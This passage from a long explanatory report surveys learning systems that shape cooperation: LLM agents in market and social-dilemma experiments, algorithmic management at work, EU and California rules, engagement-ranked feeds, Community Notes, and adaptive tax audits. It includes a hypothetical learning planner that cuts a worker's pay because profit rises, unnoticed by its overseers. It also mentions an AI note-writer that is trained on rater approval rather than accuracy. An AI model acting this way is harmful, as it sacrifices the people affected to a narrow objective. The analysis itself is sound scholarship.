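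The flower game does have a tipping point, since a pool that falls too far cannot support the group. The virtual players reproduced both the games that lasted and the games that collapsed. But each group had only four members, and every new game began with a full pool, so the experiments never tested whether a planner could rescue a group that had already collapsed. Trivedi and colleagues think that details such as when and at what scale a system is introduced can determine which pattern a society settles into, and that a bad pattern may be very hard or impossible to leave.

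**Participants game the system or its training data.** The simulated workers in the AI Economist gamed the tax rule by moving income between tax years. People can also game the process that produces the rule. If a company retrains its bonus formula every quarter on how much employees help one another, employees could help less this quarter so that the next formula pays more for helping. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that neither learned mechanisms nor the training process is guaranteed to withstand such strategies.

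The human experiments provide little evidence about this danger. A planner trained on one group's choices then managed other people, so nobody could gain by misleading it. One participant among 1,656 strangers would also have had almost no influence on the planner. Ten colleagues who supplied all the data for a planner that would manage them would have a reason to mislead it and enough influence to do so. A fair test would have the same group train and then live under several planners in succession, with its members told this in advance.

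**The population differs.** The flower study tested its planners on new people, but they came from the same recruitment website and the same two countries as the people its virtual players were modelled on. The researchers also fitted the virtual players only to games that nobody had left. The planners therefore had no training with people who leave, and those are probably the people a manager most needs to know about.

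### Language models as stand-ins for people

Researchers can now fill a simulation with agents run by large language models, the technology behind chatbots. These agents can play almost any game from its written rules, without first being trained on recordings of people playing it. If they behaved like people, researchers could avoid the cost of making those recordings.

Simulated people's behaviour depends heavily on rules that designers may treat as background details. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) had four language models trade in a small market. Four buyers valued an item at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers had costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85, so the best possible result was three trades with a total gain of 120. Chupilkin kept the values, costs and payoff instructions the same and changed only how the agents traded.

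| How the agents trade | Share of possible gain achieved | Who gets the gain |
|---|---|---|
| All submit sealed offers, which a central rule matches | 88.6% | mostly sellers |
| They arrive in random order and accept or post offers | 71.5% | mostly sellers |
| Sellers post prices | 66.5% | 83.7% to buyers |
| Buyers post prices | 66.2% | 14.3% to buyers |
| Random pairs each make one proposal | 56.4% | roughly even |

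The ranking of the models also depended on the rule. Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved 100 percent of the possible gain under central matching but only 35.2 percent when agents arrived in random order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved 81.4 percent with random arrival and 33.2 percent in pairs. Someone simulating a bonus scheme must similarly choose, for example, whether the simulated staff decide all at once or one after another, and that choice could change the result.

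Chupilkin's experiment included no people, and he cautions against reading its numbers as facts about human markets. He sees such simulations as a cheap way to generate hypotheses about where the rules matter. A planner can therefore use language-model agents to help find a loophole before a trial, but they can't replace a comparison with real people, which the flower study's virtual players passed.

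### What makes language-model agents cooperate

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare ways to sustain cooperation among language-model agents in *CoopEval*. They told each agent to maximise its own points, so the study concerns self-interested software rather than imitations of people. The agents ran on models released in 2024 and 2025 and played four social dilemmas, including a prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game.

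Each mechanism changes the situation around the dilemma:

- **Repetition:** the same agents meet again with a probability of 80 percent after each round, and see what happened in the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** agents change partners every round but see the partner's recent actions. A fuller version also shows how the partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- **Mediation:** agents can let a mediator choose for them. It might cooperate if both delegate and defect otherwise, so nobody loses by delegating.
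- **Contracts:** agents agree on payments to one another. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, defecting always gains a player 1 point, so a promise to pay 1.5 points for defecting against a cooperator makes cooperation the better choice.

The agents themselves proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts. In the table, 0 percent is what everyone would earn if all defected, and 100 percent is what they would earn if all cooperated. The last column shows the result after a simulated process in which models that earn more gradually replace those that earn less.

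| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, fuller version | 23% | – |
| Reputation, partner's actions only | 32% | – |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, the fuller reputation system, mediation and contracts can all sustain full cooperation among rational players, so the theory doesn't predict the large gaps in the middle column. The gaps arose partly because weaker models handled some mechanisms badly. For example, GPT-4o and a small Qwen model often failed to delegate to the mediator. Selection removed most of this problem by making such models rarer, but without a mechanism it removed the cooperative models.

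Language models of different generations cooperate to different degrees, which is a reason for caution about using these agents in place of people. Tewolde and colleagues cite *Nicer than Humans* (2025), in which Fontana, Pierri and Aiello found earlier language models especially forgiving compared with people in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In CoopEval's games without a mechanism, GPT-4o, the oldest model tested, cooperated about half the time in most games, while newer models almost always defected. A planner trained on such agents might therefore be too trusting or too harsh with people, depending on the model generation used.

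This could mislead a designer about reputation, for example. Reputation was the weakest mechanism among the language-model agents, which cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no history. But people in the Clean Up game contributed more when others could identify them and see what they did. The two games differ too much for a direct comparison, but a designer who tested mechanisms only on these agents might well have discarded one that helps people cooperate.

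## Use in workplaces

A firm already has most parts of the loop. Its software records messages, calls, locations, output and customer ratings, and its managers control shifts, teams, pay and feedback. Researchers call software that automates or supports managers' tasks "algorithmic management". The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists 15 uses in three groups: instructing workers (by assigning shifts or clients), monitoring them (by tracking their speed, location or tone on calls) and evaluating them (by setting targets, rewarding good work or keeping a leaderboard).

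The table comes from *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025), a survey of managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. According to ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026), 90 percent of the American managers had at least one algorithmic management tool, compared with 79 percent in Europe and 40 percent in Japan. Evaluation tools were very common only in the United States. Many managers thought the tools improved their decisions, but they also said that accountability was unclear and the tools' logic was hard to follow.

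These figures don't show how many firms use a learning system, because the survey counts simple software too. The table below shows three ways to assign unpopular Saturday shifts in a shop.

| | Who changes the rule | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Nobody, until someone rewrites it | Staff with the lowest customer ratings work on Saturdays |
| Human-driven loop | A manager | She checks sales every quarter and adjusts the rating cut-off |
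| Learning system | The software | It tries different assignments and repeats those that were followed by higher sales |

An employee who gets the Saturday shift may be unable to tell which of the three led to it. The objective is also the employer's in each case. A system that maximises sales will encourage staff to cooperate only where cooperation increases sales, and it gives no weight to their free Saturdays unless someone adds them to the objective.

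### Badges and shared coffee breaks

The best-known attempt to measure cooperation at work used badges that Pentland's group developed to record who is near whom and how they talk. Nature's *Get a (social) life* describes a study by his colleague Benjamin Waber, which found that workers in tightly knit groups were more productive than isolated ones, but that communication at the wrong time reduced productivity. In a Gallup interview, Pentland reported that badge wearers with more social connections were the most productive, even if they only talked about basketball.

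Both findings are correlations. Friendly contact may make people better at their jobs, but colleagues may also seek out people who already do their jobs well. To separate these explanations, researchers need to change who has contact with whom and measure the effect on job performance.

Waber, Pentland and colleagues studied a bank's call centre in *Productivity Through Coffee Breaks* (2010). They first found that employees in closely connected groups finished calls faster. The centre had been staggering breaks to keep someone on the phones at all times. When employees took breaks together instead, their groups became more closely connected. Pentland wrote in *The New Science of Building Great Teams* (2012) that the average time per call then fell by 8 percent overall and by more than 20 percent in the weaker teams. The manager expected to gain $15 million a year by extending the schedule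 to the bank's ten call centres.

Pentland's article describes no control group, so something else that changed at the centre might have caused these gains. Rest is one possible cause, because the new schedule changed when people rested as well as whom they rested with. *The Microstructure of Work* (2016) found that unexpected breaks can, under certain conditions, improve performance immediately afterwards.

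The larger gain in the weaker teams might also be partly luck. Suppose a team answers 100 calls an hour on average but varies between 90 and 110. If a manager chooses it in a week when it answers 90, she can expect about 100 the next week, an 11 percent improvement, even if the new breaks have no effect. The same doubt applies to a Japanese study that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Did you know peer interaction improves productivity at work* describes. An underperforming call-centre team became 13 percent more productive after its members had to take breaks together.

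At the call centre, badges supplied the measurements, researchers suggested a change, and a manager made it. No learning system ran the centre. The bank could easily have run a fair test by drawing lots to decide which teams shared their breaks first and comparing them with the teams still waiting.

### Does feedback make teams work better?

Pentland's group also used the badges to give people feedback during small meetings. In *Meeting Mediator* (2008), Taemie Kim and colleagues showed participants on their phones how the conversation was going, which reduced the difference in behaviour between dominant members and the rest. They wrote only that such changes "may lead to higher performance", which is a reasonable summary of the evidence.

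A method that uses much less technology has more evidence behind it. *The Productivity Measurement and Enhancement System* (Pritchard et al., 2008) pooled 83 field studies in which work groups helped design their own performance measures, received regular reports on them and met to discuss improvements. Productivity rose substantially, and in some cases the gains lasted for years. This is probably the best evidence that measured feedback can help a team. But the groups also held meetings and helped choose the measures, so the gains can't be attributed to feedback alone. A planner that chose the measures itself would leave out the group's role in designing them, which was part of the method that worked.

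Feedback can also do harm. *Team Incentives* (Oriana Bandiera, Iwan Barankay and Imran Rasul, 2013) studied fruit pickers who chose their own teams. Average productivity fell by 14 percent when the farm began to publish a ranking of the teams, but after the farm added a cash prize for the best team, it was 24 percent higher than with no ranking. Both changes led workers to team up with people of similar ability instead of their friends. A planner that tried the ranking first because it costs nothing would have lowered productivity.

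Recent field experiments have tested AI that assists staff instead of managing them. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble to develop product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without an AI assistant. Individuals with AI did about as well as pairs without it. The assistant also helped technical and commercial staff produce ideas that drew on both fields, which is a common reason for pairing them.

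Harang Ju and Sinan Aral randomly assigned 2,310 people to make advertisements with a human partner or an AI agent (*Collaborating with AI Agents*, 2025). Those with an AI partner produced 60 percent more per person but sent 23 percent fewer social messages. The AI did not try to make people cooperate, but the results suggest that a firm could raise output while its employees have less reason to turn to one another. This would count as a success on a score based on output.

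### When software does the evaluating

Being measured may change how people treat their colleagues. *Deployment of Algorithms in Management Tasks Reduces Prosocial Motivation* (Granulo, Caprioli and colleagues, 2024) reports five pre-registered studies with 3,153 participants, using both field and experimental data. People were less motivated to help others when algorithms took part in managing them. The researchers' explanation is that algorithmic management leads people to see their co-workers more as tools and less as individuals with feelings.

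In one of the experiments, participants read about a workplace where a manager either evaluated performance or planned schedules, alone or with an algorithm. The researchers report that motivation to help fell only when the algorithm was used to evaluate performance (Technical University of Munich [TUM], 2024). A firm might therefore be able to use software to plan schedules without this side effect. But participants reported what they thought they would do in an imaginary workplace, which is weaker evidence than a record of whether they helped.

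*Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, by Abel, Dawi and colleagues, measured the actual effort of 1,491 American volunteers who wrote fundraising messages for an anti-hunger charity. The study randomly varied whether a person or an AI evaluated the messages. AI evaluation reduced effort by 11 to 14 percent among volunteers with low commitment. The earlier research on crowding out found that payment can weaken goodwill, and here a change of evaluator seems to have had the same effect.

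A third experiment appears to contradict these results. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025), 382 people did repeated production tasks under a human manager, an AI manager or a mixture of the two. The AI manager gave lower ratings and cut wages by 40 percent, but the workers were no less motivated and felt no less fairly treated. They reacted less emotionally to a bad evaluation from an AI than to one from a person.

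The results are compatible, because someone can keep up her own output while helping others less. Together they describe a serious problem for a learning planner. Suppose a worker produces goods worth 100 and earns 50. If the planner cuts her pay to 30 and her output stays the same, the firm's profit rises from 50 to 70, so the planner keeps the cut. Her anger might have stopped a human manager from doing this. If she also stops helping a new colleague, the loss will appear months later in someone else's results, and the planner is unlikely to connect it with the pay cut.

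### Cooperation with colleagues, compliance with the employer

Cooperation among workers benefits their colleagues, whereas compliance means doing what the employer wants. An employee who helps a colleague finish an order does both, but the two can also conflict.

Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2005) found a clear case on a fruit farm, described in *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives*. The farm paid a lower rate per kilo on days when the average worker picked more. In a simplified version, ten pickers divide 1,000 coins in proportion to what each picks:

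- If everyone picks 100 kilos, each gets 100 coins.
- If everyone picks 60 kilos, each still gets 100 coins, for much less work.
- If one picks 100 while the others pick 60, she gets 156 coins and the others get about 94 each.

This is a social dilemma in which cooperating means working slowly, because fast pickers reduce the others' pay. The real pickers held back only when they could see one another. When the farm switched to a fixed rate per kilo, which removed the effect on others' pay, productivity rose by at least half. A planner that measured cooperation by kilos picked would have given these workers their lowest scores when they were cooperating most.

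Some ride-hailing drivers have worked together to manipulate the algorithms that set their pay. In 2019 the Washington television station WJLA reported that Uber and Lyft drivers at Reagan National Airport switched off their apps together for a minute or two, several times a night. The software registered a shortage of drivers and raised fares, and the drivers then switched their apps back on to collect the higher fares. They had to trust one another to stay offline and pass up rides until fares rose. In *Hands on the Wheel*, Mareike Möhlmann and Lior Zalmanson (2017) found drivers discussing the same tactic in interviews and on an online forum.

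This cooperation among drivers came at passengers' expense, so it isn't obviously a good thing. But in the platform's data it just looks like unreliability. If the platform's system learned to prevent it, for example by sending regular participants to different areas, more drivers would be available, but they would cooperate less.

Workplace measures of cooperation can also reflect compliance. If a firm scores how fast employees answer colleagues' messages, the score rises when people become more helpful, but also when they fear a bad rating and send useless replies at 11 at night. It falls if a team agrees that nobody answers after six, even though this benefits all of them. The firm could ask people who needed help whether they got it, and compare their answers with a measure that doesn't affect anyone's pay. If reply times improve but the answers don't, the system is producing compliance.

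### The European Union's rules for platforms

The European Union's Platform Work Directive is the most detailed attempt to regulate such a loop. It covers companies that organise paid work through an app or website and use automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. It doesn't cover ordinary offices that use the same software. Several of the duties the directive imposes correspond to parts of the loop.

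| Part of the loop | What the platform must do |
|---|---|
| Measurement | Not process data on emotional states or private conversations, and collect nothing while people are off duty |
| The rule | Disclose the main parameters behind decisions and their relative importance, and give notice of changes that affect working conditions |
| Decisions | Have a human being decide on any suspension or closure of an account |
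| Objections | Explain decisions, and answer a request for review within two weeks |
| Effects | Evaluate the impact at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved |

The staff who oversee the system must have the authority to override it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. If an evaluation finds that decisions have violated someone's rights, the platform must take the necessary steps to prevent a repeat, which can mean changing the system or switching it off. Platforms must also give workers a private channel to communicate with one another and may not monitor it. Couriers could use it to organise a union or to plan a joint switch-off like the one at Reagan National.

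The directive suits fixed systems better than learning ones. A platform must disclose the aim of its monitoring, but the required disclosures for decision-making systems don't include the objective. A driver might therefore find out that her acceptance rate counts for more than her ratings, but not that the system maximises the company's margin. The Reward Reports that Gilbert and colleagues propose would provide this information. An evaluation every two years is also too infrequent for a rule that may change every week.

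Before a platform introduces or substantially changes such a system, it must inform and consult the workers' representatives, who may bring in an expert. If the platform has more than 250 workers in the country, it pays for the expert. These rights belong to people in an employment relationship. Self-employed people have a right to information, but the platform doesn't have to consult their representatives. The directive requires states to presume employment where a platform directs and controls the work, unless the platform proves otherwise.

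Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), a Hungarian summary of reporting by EUobserver. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of it. Human Rights Watch's *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections* (2026) listed eight states, including Germany, that had not published a draft by late November. The European Commission can take late states to court, and the court can fine them. Until a state acts, a courier there generally can't enforce the new rights against a platform.

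Meeting the deadline may not change much. When Estonia's bill was still a draft, dv.ee's *Платформы довольны* (2026) reported that the ride-hailing company Bolt welcomed the government's minimal approach and expected its drivers to remain independent contractors. If Bolt is right, those drivers will get more information about the algorithm but no right to be consulted before it changes.

### California's law on dismissals

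California's No Robo Bosses Act applies to employers generally, but to far fewer decisions. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the result, and the employer may not use it if that person can't corroborate it or finds it misleading. The employer must give the employee written notice, and she can ask for a description of the data about her. Each violation carries a civil penalty of $500, and courts can also award damages.

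A cooperation planner would normally adjust pay, shifts, teams and feedback, and the human review requirement covers these changes only if they amount to discipline. A broader bill would have covered most employment decisions and independent contractors, and required notice before use (National Law Review, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, 2026). Newsom vetoed it in 2025, objecting that it imposed notification requirements on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools" (Elletson, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, 2025). A separate law, in force from January 2027, bans AI surveillance tools that infer employees' emotions, with an exception for safety.

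The review requirement also became weaker during drafting. An earlier version of the 2026 bill, summarised in an analysis for the California Legislature, required the reviewer to conduct an independent investigation. The final law lets the reviewer corroborate the decision with the same data that produced it. For example, a system might rate an employee as unhelpful because she answers few messages, when she actually helps people at their desks. A reviewer who checks the message log will see that she answers few messages and can confirm her dismissal.

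## Use on online platforms and in public administration

Far more people use learning systems on their phones than at work. Facebook, X and TikTok use such systems to choose which posts each user sees first, and therefore which people the user hears from and how angry those people sound. Social media feeds are the largest example in use of software that shapes how people treat one another, although the companies built them mostly to keep people clicking, watching and replying.

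### How a feed ranks posts

For each post it could show, a ranking program estimates how likely this particular user is to like it, comment on it, share it and so on. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reaction) + w₃ × P(comment) + …

The posts with the highest scores go to the top. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that in April 2023 Twitter (now X) used ten types of engagement to score posts, including whether the user would linger on a tweet for at least two minutes.

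In the example below, a like is worth 1 point and an emoji reaction, such as a heart or an angry face, is worth 5. Nieman Lab (2021) reports this ratio for Facebook. The 15 points for a comment and all the probabilities are invented.

| Post | Like | Reaction | Comment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 10% | 1% | 1% | 0.30 |
| An insult aimed at one party's voters | 4% | 3% | 4% | 0.79 |

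The insult wins easily, even though fewer people would like it, because a comment earns its points whether it is friendly or furious.

The program updates its predictions as people react to posts. At the same time, engineers change the weights and keep the versions that bring users back more often.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In 2018 Facebook tried to use its ranking to bring people together. Mosseri (2018), then head of the company's News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the feed would favour "posts that spark conversations and meaningful interactions between people". Inside Facebook, the new score was called meaningful social interactions, or MSI.

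Facebook's staff had little time to choose the weights. In an internal note from December 2017, quoted by CNN Business, an employee asked how research could determine in little more than a month how much a like should count relative to a comment. A Facebook spokeswoman said that a significant amount of research had led to the "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) metric, and that the company had tested various versions before launch.

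A score based on comments and shares counts arguments in the same way as other conversations. The Wall Street Journal (2021) reviewed internal documents that quote a complaint from Jonah Peretti, the head of the media company BuzzFeed. A BuzzFeed post about things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. Its articles on self-care and animals had trouble reaching readers. This is exo-feedback as Gilbert and colleagues use the term, because the ranking changed what publishers had reason to write.

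In an undated internal document, Facebook staff proposed a partial repair: ranking all posts without a model that predicted further resharing. They had already limited the model's use for posts on civic matters and health, and they cited "proven effects on misinformation". They also planned to measure the change's effect on MSI and the number of sessions, so the company would have judged the repair partly by the score it was supposed to correct.

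### Does engagement ranking make people hostile?

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues measured how much hostility Twitter's ranking added to what users saw. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order. The table gives the difference between the ranked and chronological tweets in standard deviations, so 0.5 would be half the typical spread among chronological tweets.

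| What users rated | Ranked minus chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's own feeling about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The last two rows show that users valued the ranked tweets very slightly more overall but valued the political ones less. This bears on the usual defence of engagement ranking, that it gives people what they want, because it suggests the ranking was not simply meeting a demand for angry political tweets.

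Milli and colleagues used the same tweets to simulate ranking by what people say they want instead. Anger and partisanship fell, but mainly because the new ranking dropped tweets from the other side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as under engagement ranking. A variant that broke ties between equally wanted tweets by favouring the less hostile one avoided most of this problem, though the researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to rank.

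It is less clear whether the ranking has a lasting effect on people, because users in this study reported their feelings straight after each tweet. When researchers gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed around the 2020 American election, they found no significant effect on how those users felt about the other party. But everyone else kept the usual feed and publishers kept writing for it, so this kind of experiment can't show what would happen if BuzzFeed no longer had a reason to provoke arguments.

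### Rewarding agreement across divides

A platform can instead rank posts higher when they appeal to people who normally disagree. Researchers call this bridging, and its largest application is Community Notes on X, which began in 2021 as Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note to everyone only if its ratings pass a test. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since introduced similar schemes.

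Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, published the model behind the test. It predicts the rating that rater u gives note n as:

rating = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) × f(n)

Here μ is the overall mean, i(u) is the rater's leniency, i(n) is the note's quality, and f(u) and f(n) are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. If both viewpoints have the same sign, their product raises the predicted rating. If the signs differ, it lowers the rating. In the original version, the calculation had four steps:

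1. Leave out notes with fewer than 5 ratings and raters with fewer than 10.
2. Find the values that best reproduce the actual ratings, with a penalty on large values. The penalty on quality and leniency is five times the penalty on viewpoints.
3. Remove raters who agreed with the provisional verdicts less than 66 percent of the time, and repeat the calculation.
4. Show every note whose quality is at least 0.40.

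Nobody tells the model who is on the left or the right. It works out viewpoints from who tends to agree with whom.

The next table applies the second step to three notes. For simplicity, the overall mean is 0.3, every rater has a leniency of 0, and viewpoints are −1 for raters on the left and +1 for raters on the right.

| Ratings | Helpful | Quality | Note's viewpoint | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
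| 10 on the left say helpful, nobody on the right votes | 100% | 0.12 | −0.58 | No |
| 40 on the left say helpful, 10 on the right say not | 80% | 0.20 | −0.50 | No |
| 10 on the left and 6 of 10 on the right say helpful | 80% | 0.50 | −0.20 | Yes |

The first note has unanimous support, and its ratings are 0.7 above the mean. The model could attribute this to quality or to a shared viewpoint. The penalty on quality is five times as large, so the model attributes five sixths of the 0.7 to viewpoint. The other two notes have majorities of the same size, but only the note with support on both sides passes.

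X's current model is more complicated. It also requires a note's own viewpoint score to be within 0.5 of zero, and *Two Fault Lines* (2026) lists further models for particular topics and groups of raters. Each model still places people on a single line, which crudely describes someone who sides with one camp on vaccines and the other on taxes.

### How well Community Notes works

In a 2022 survey of Twitter users, Wojcik and colleagues found that people who saw a note selected by the model were about 26 percent less likely to agree with the misleading tweet. The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

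Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, used 40,078 posts to estimate how notes affect a post's spread. They compared each post that received a note with a weighted average of similar posts whose proposed notes never appeared. After a note appeared, the post gained 46.1 percent fewer reposts and 13.5 percent fewer views than it otherwise would have. Over the post's whole life, the reductions were only 11.6 and 5.5 percent, because much of the spread came before the note. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) cites conflicting estimates from one group of researchers, who first found a 61 percent reduction in spread and later found no effect on engagement.

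X published 8.3 percent of proposed Community Notes between January 2021 and January 2025, after an average delay of 26 hours, according to figures cited in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025). *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) found that 30.2 percent of displayed notes later lost their helpful status and disappeared. Once a note was visible, raters who shared its author's outlook added support, while raters with the opposite outlook voted it down. Notes on divisive subjects such as health and politics were among the most likely to disappear.

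Truong and colleagues also ran X's code on simulated raters to compare its results with each note's true quality. When every rater judged every note, the model missed only 1.3 percent of the helpful notes. When ratings were as sparse as they are on X, it missed more than 40 percent, even though all the raters were honest. When about 12 percent of raters consistently voted down notes they found helpful, even without coordinating, the model missed every helpful note. It is unknown how many real raters do this, but the simulation suggests that too few ratings are a problem even without sabotage.

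A minority of the volunteers also supplies most of the ratings. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, studied about 184 million ratings and found that about 20 percent of raters supplied about 80 percent of them. The most active raters were also more partisan than the rest. When Nudo and colleagues reran the model with different sets of raters, a note's outcome often depended on a few dozen people.

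Since September 2025, X has let AI programs write Community Notes, while human raters still decide which ones appear. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that the largest of these programs wrote 52 percent of the notes shown in June 2026. The number of helpful notes per day had risen by 86 percent about a year after the first AI writer joined. The researchers work for the company that runs X, so these are the company's own figures.

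This program learns from past ratings which posts are worth a note, and it deletes notes that raters seem unlikely to find helpful. Its objective is to maximise the number of notes rated helpful. That overlaps with accuracy, but a plainly false claim can be too contentious for raters on opposing sides to agree on a correction. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of fact-checking across languages, warns that bridging may neglect these claims. Training the program on raters' approval does not reward it for making up for this neglect.

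### Reranking feeds to reduce hostility

Two field experiments have tested whether reordering people's social media feeds makes them less hostile to the opposing political party. Both used browser extensions, so the researchers didn't need the platforms' permission.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; final version in *Science*, 2025) describes two experiments with X users in the summer before the 2024 American election. A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. In one experiment, a browser extension moved posts that expressed at least four of these attitudes far down the feed for one group and left them in place for a comparison group. A parallel experiment added such posts to the feed instead.

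In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) compared five alternative rankings with the platforms' own. Three came from a competition among researchers, and the organisers chose the other two. One ranking promoted compassionate and well-reasoned posts, and a second did the same but also demoted insults and outrage. A third added posts that break political stereotypes, a fourth favoured posts likely to appeal to both parties, and the fifth inserted news from credible sources.

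| | Piccardi and colleagues | Stray and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,256 | 9,386 |
| Feeds changed | X | Facebook, Reddit and X |
| Duration | 10 days, 7 of them with the new feed | Six months |
| Main effect, on a scale of 100 degrees | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party with fewer hostile posts, 2.5 colder with more | Gap between feelings for own and other party 1.5 degrees smaller |
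| Time on the platform | No significant change | Slightly down on Facebook and Reddit, up 0.32 minutes a day on X |
| Not changed | Mobile apps, other people's feeds | Mobile apps, other people's feeds |

Both effects are small. In the longer study, the overall measure of hostility fell by 0.027 standard deviations, so the average person with a new feed would be at about the 49th percentile of hostility among people with the normal feed. People's feelings towards the two parties moved closer together partly because they felt cooler towards their own. General trust in people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. Stray and colleagues found no effect on empathy with the other side, support for political violence, knowledge of the news or well-being, and participants reported a slightly worse experience of the platforms.

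The researchers had registered ten outcomes in advance. If the outcomes were independent and each had a 5 percent chance of appearing significant by luck, about 40 percent of such studies would find at least one that did. The effect on hostility is more believable than that figure implies, because hostility fell under all five rankings and Piccardi and colleagues had found a similar change. But only two of the five rankings produced a significant reduction on their own, the one that also demoted outrage and the one that added news.

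Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform changed everyone's feed, because people would also receive calmer posts from one another and publishers would adapt. This is plausible but untested. In both experiments, the researchers decided in advance what each ranking should favour, and no program measured how hostile people were and adjusted the ranking in response. A feed that learns to reduce hostility has therefore not yet been tested in a trial of this kind.

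### Tax audits that learn

Governments can steer people with powers that platforms lack, such as fines and inspections. Paying tax is a social dilemma on a national scale. A tax authority can check only a small share of returns, so it has to choose which ones to check.

Henderson and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, treat the choice of which tax returns to audit as a bandit problem, in which a program must find the best options by trying them. They worked with the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and used records of past audits. Each year the program picks a batch of returns to audit, learns how much unpaid tax the audits found, and updates its predictions.

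The IRS also needs to know how much tax people fail to pay overall, and auditing only suspicious returns distorts that estimate. Suppose unpaid tax averages $100 on 900 simple returns and $2,000 on 100 complex ones. The true average across all the returns is $290. If the agency audits 45 simple and 50 complex returns, it finds an average of $1,100.

A remedy is to select returns at random with known, unequal chances. Here a simple return had a 5 percent chance of an audit and a complex one 50 percent, so the agency can count each simple audit 20 times and each complex one twice, which brings the estimate back to $290. This works only if every return has some chance of selection, so the agency has to audit some people it doesn't suspect. Henderson and colleagues found that a method that selects returns this way could recover about as much money as methods that don't.

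The method was tested on historical tax returns, so taxpayers could not react to it. In live use, accountants would notice which deductions attract audits and advise their clients accordingly. The simulated workers in the AI Economist gamed their taxes in a similar way.

The choice of reward also affects who gets audited. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn et al., 2023) estimated that the IRS had audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, although the agency doesn't record race. In simulations, a program that maximised the unpaid tax it found would not have audited Black taxpayers at a higher rate, but one that minimised the number of audits that found nothing tended to do so. Wrongful demands for money can ruin people, as the Dutch benefits scandal and Australia's Robodebt scheme showed.

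### Policy trials that adapt

A government can also use a learning system to find out which version of a programme works. An ordinary trial assigns equal numbers of people to each version throughout. *Adaptive Treatment Assignment in Experiments for Policy Choice* (2021), by the economists Maximilian Kasy and Anja Sautmann, proposes dividing the trial into waves and assigning more people to the more promising versions after each one.

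Thompson sampling, which Pentland's theory of group learning also uses, would assign people to each version in proportion to the probability p that it is the best. Once one version is far ahead, almost everyone gets it, and the trial provides little information about the runner-up. Kasy and Sautmann instead make each version's share proportional to p × (1 − p). If three versions have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent, their shares of the next wave are 44, 39 and 17 percent. The runner-up gets more people than under Thompson sampling, which helps to establish whether the leader is better.

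They used the method in India to choose among six ways of recruiting farmers for a phone-based agricultural advice service. *An Adaptive Targeted Field Experiment* (2024), by Stefano Caria, Kasy and colleagues, describes an adaptive trial in Jordan that offered job seekers a small cash grant, information or psychological support. The immediate effects on employment were small, but after four months the cash had considerably raised the employment and earnings of Syrian refugees. A program that learned only from the early results would have had little basis for favouring the cash, just as the planner in the coins game would drop a fine before it started to work.

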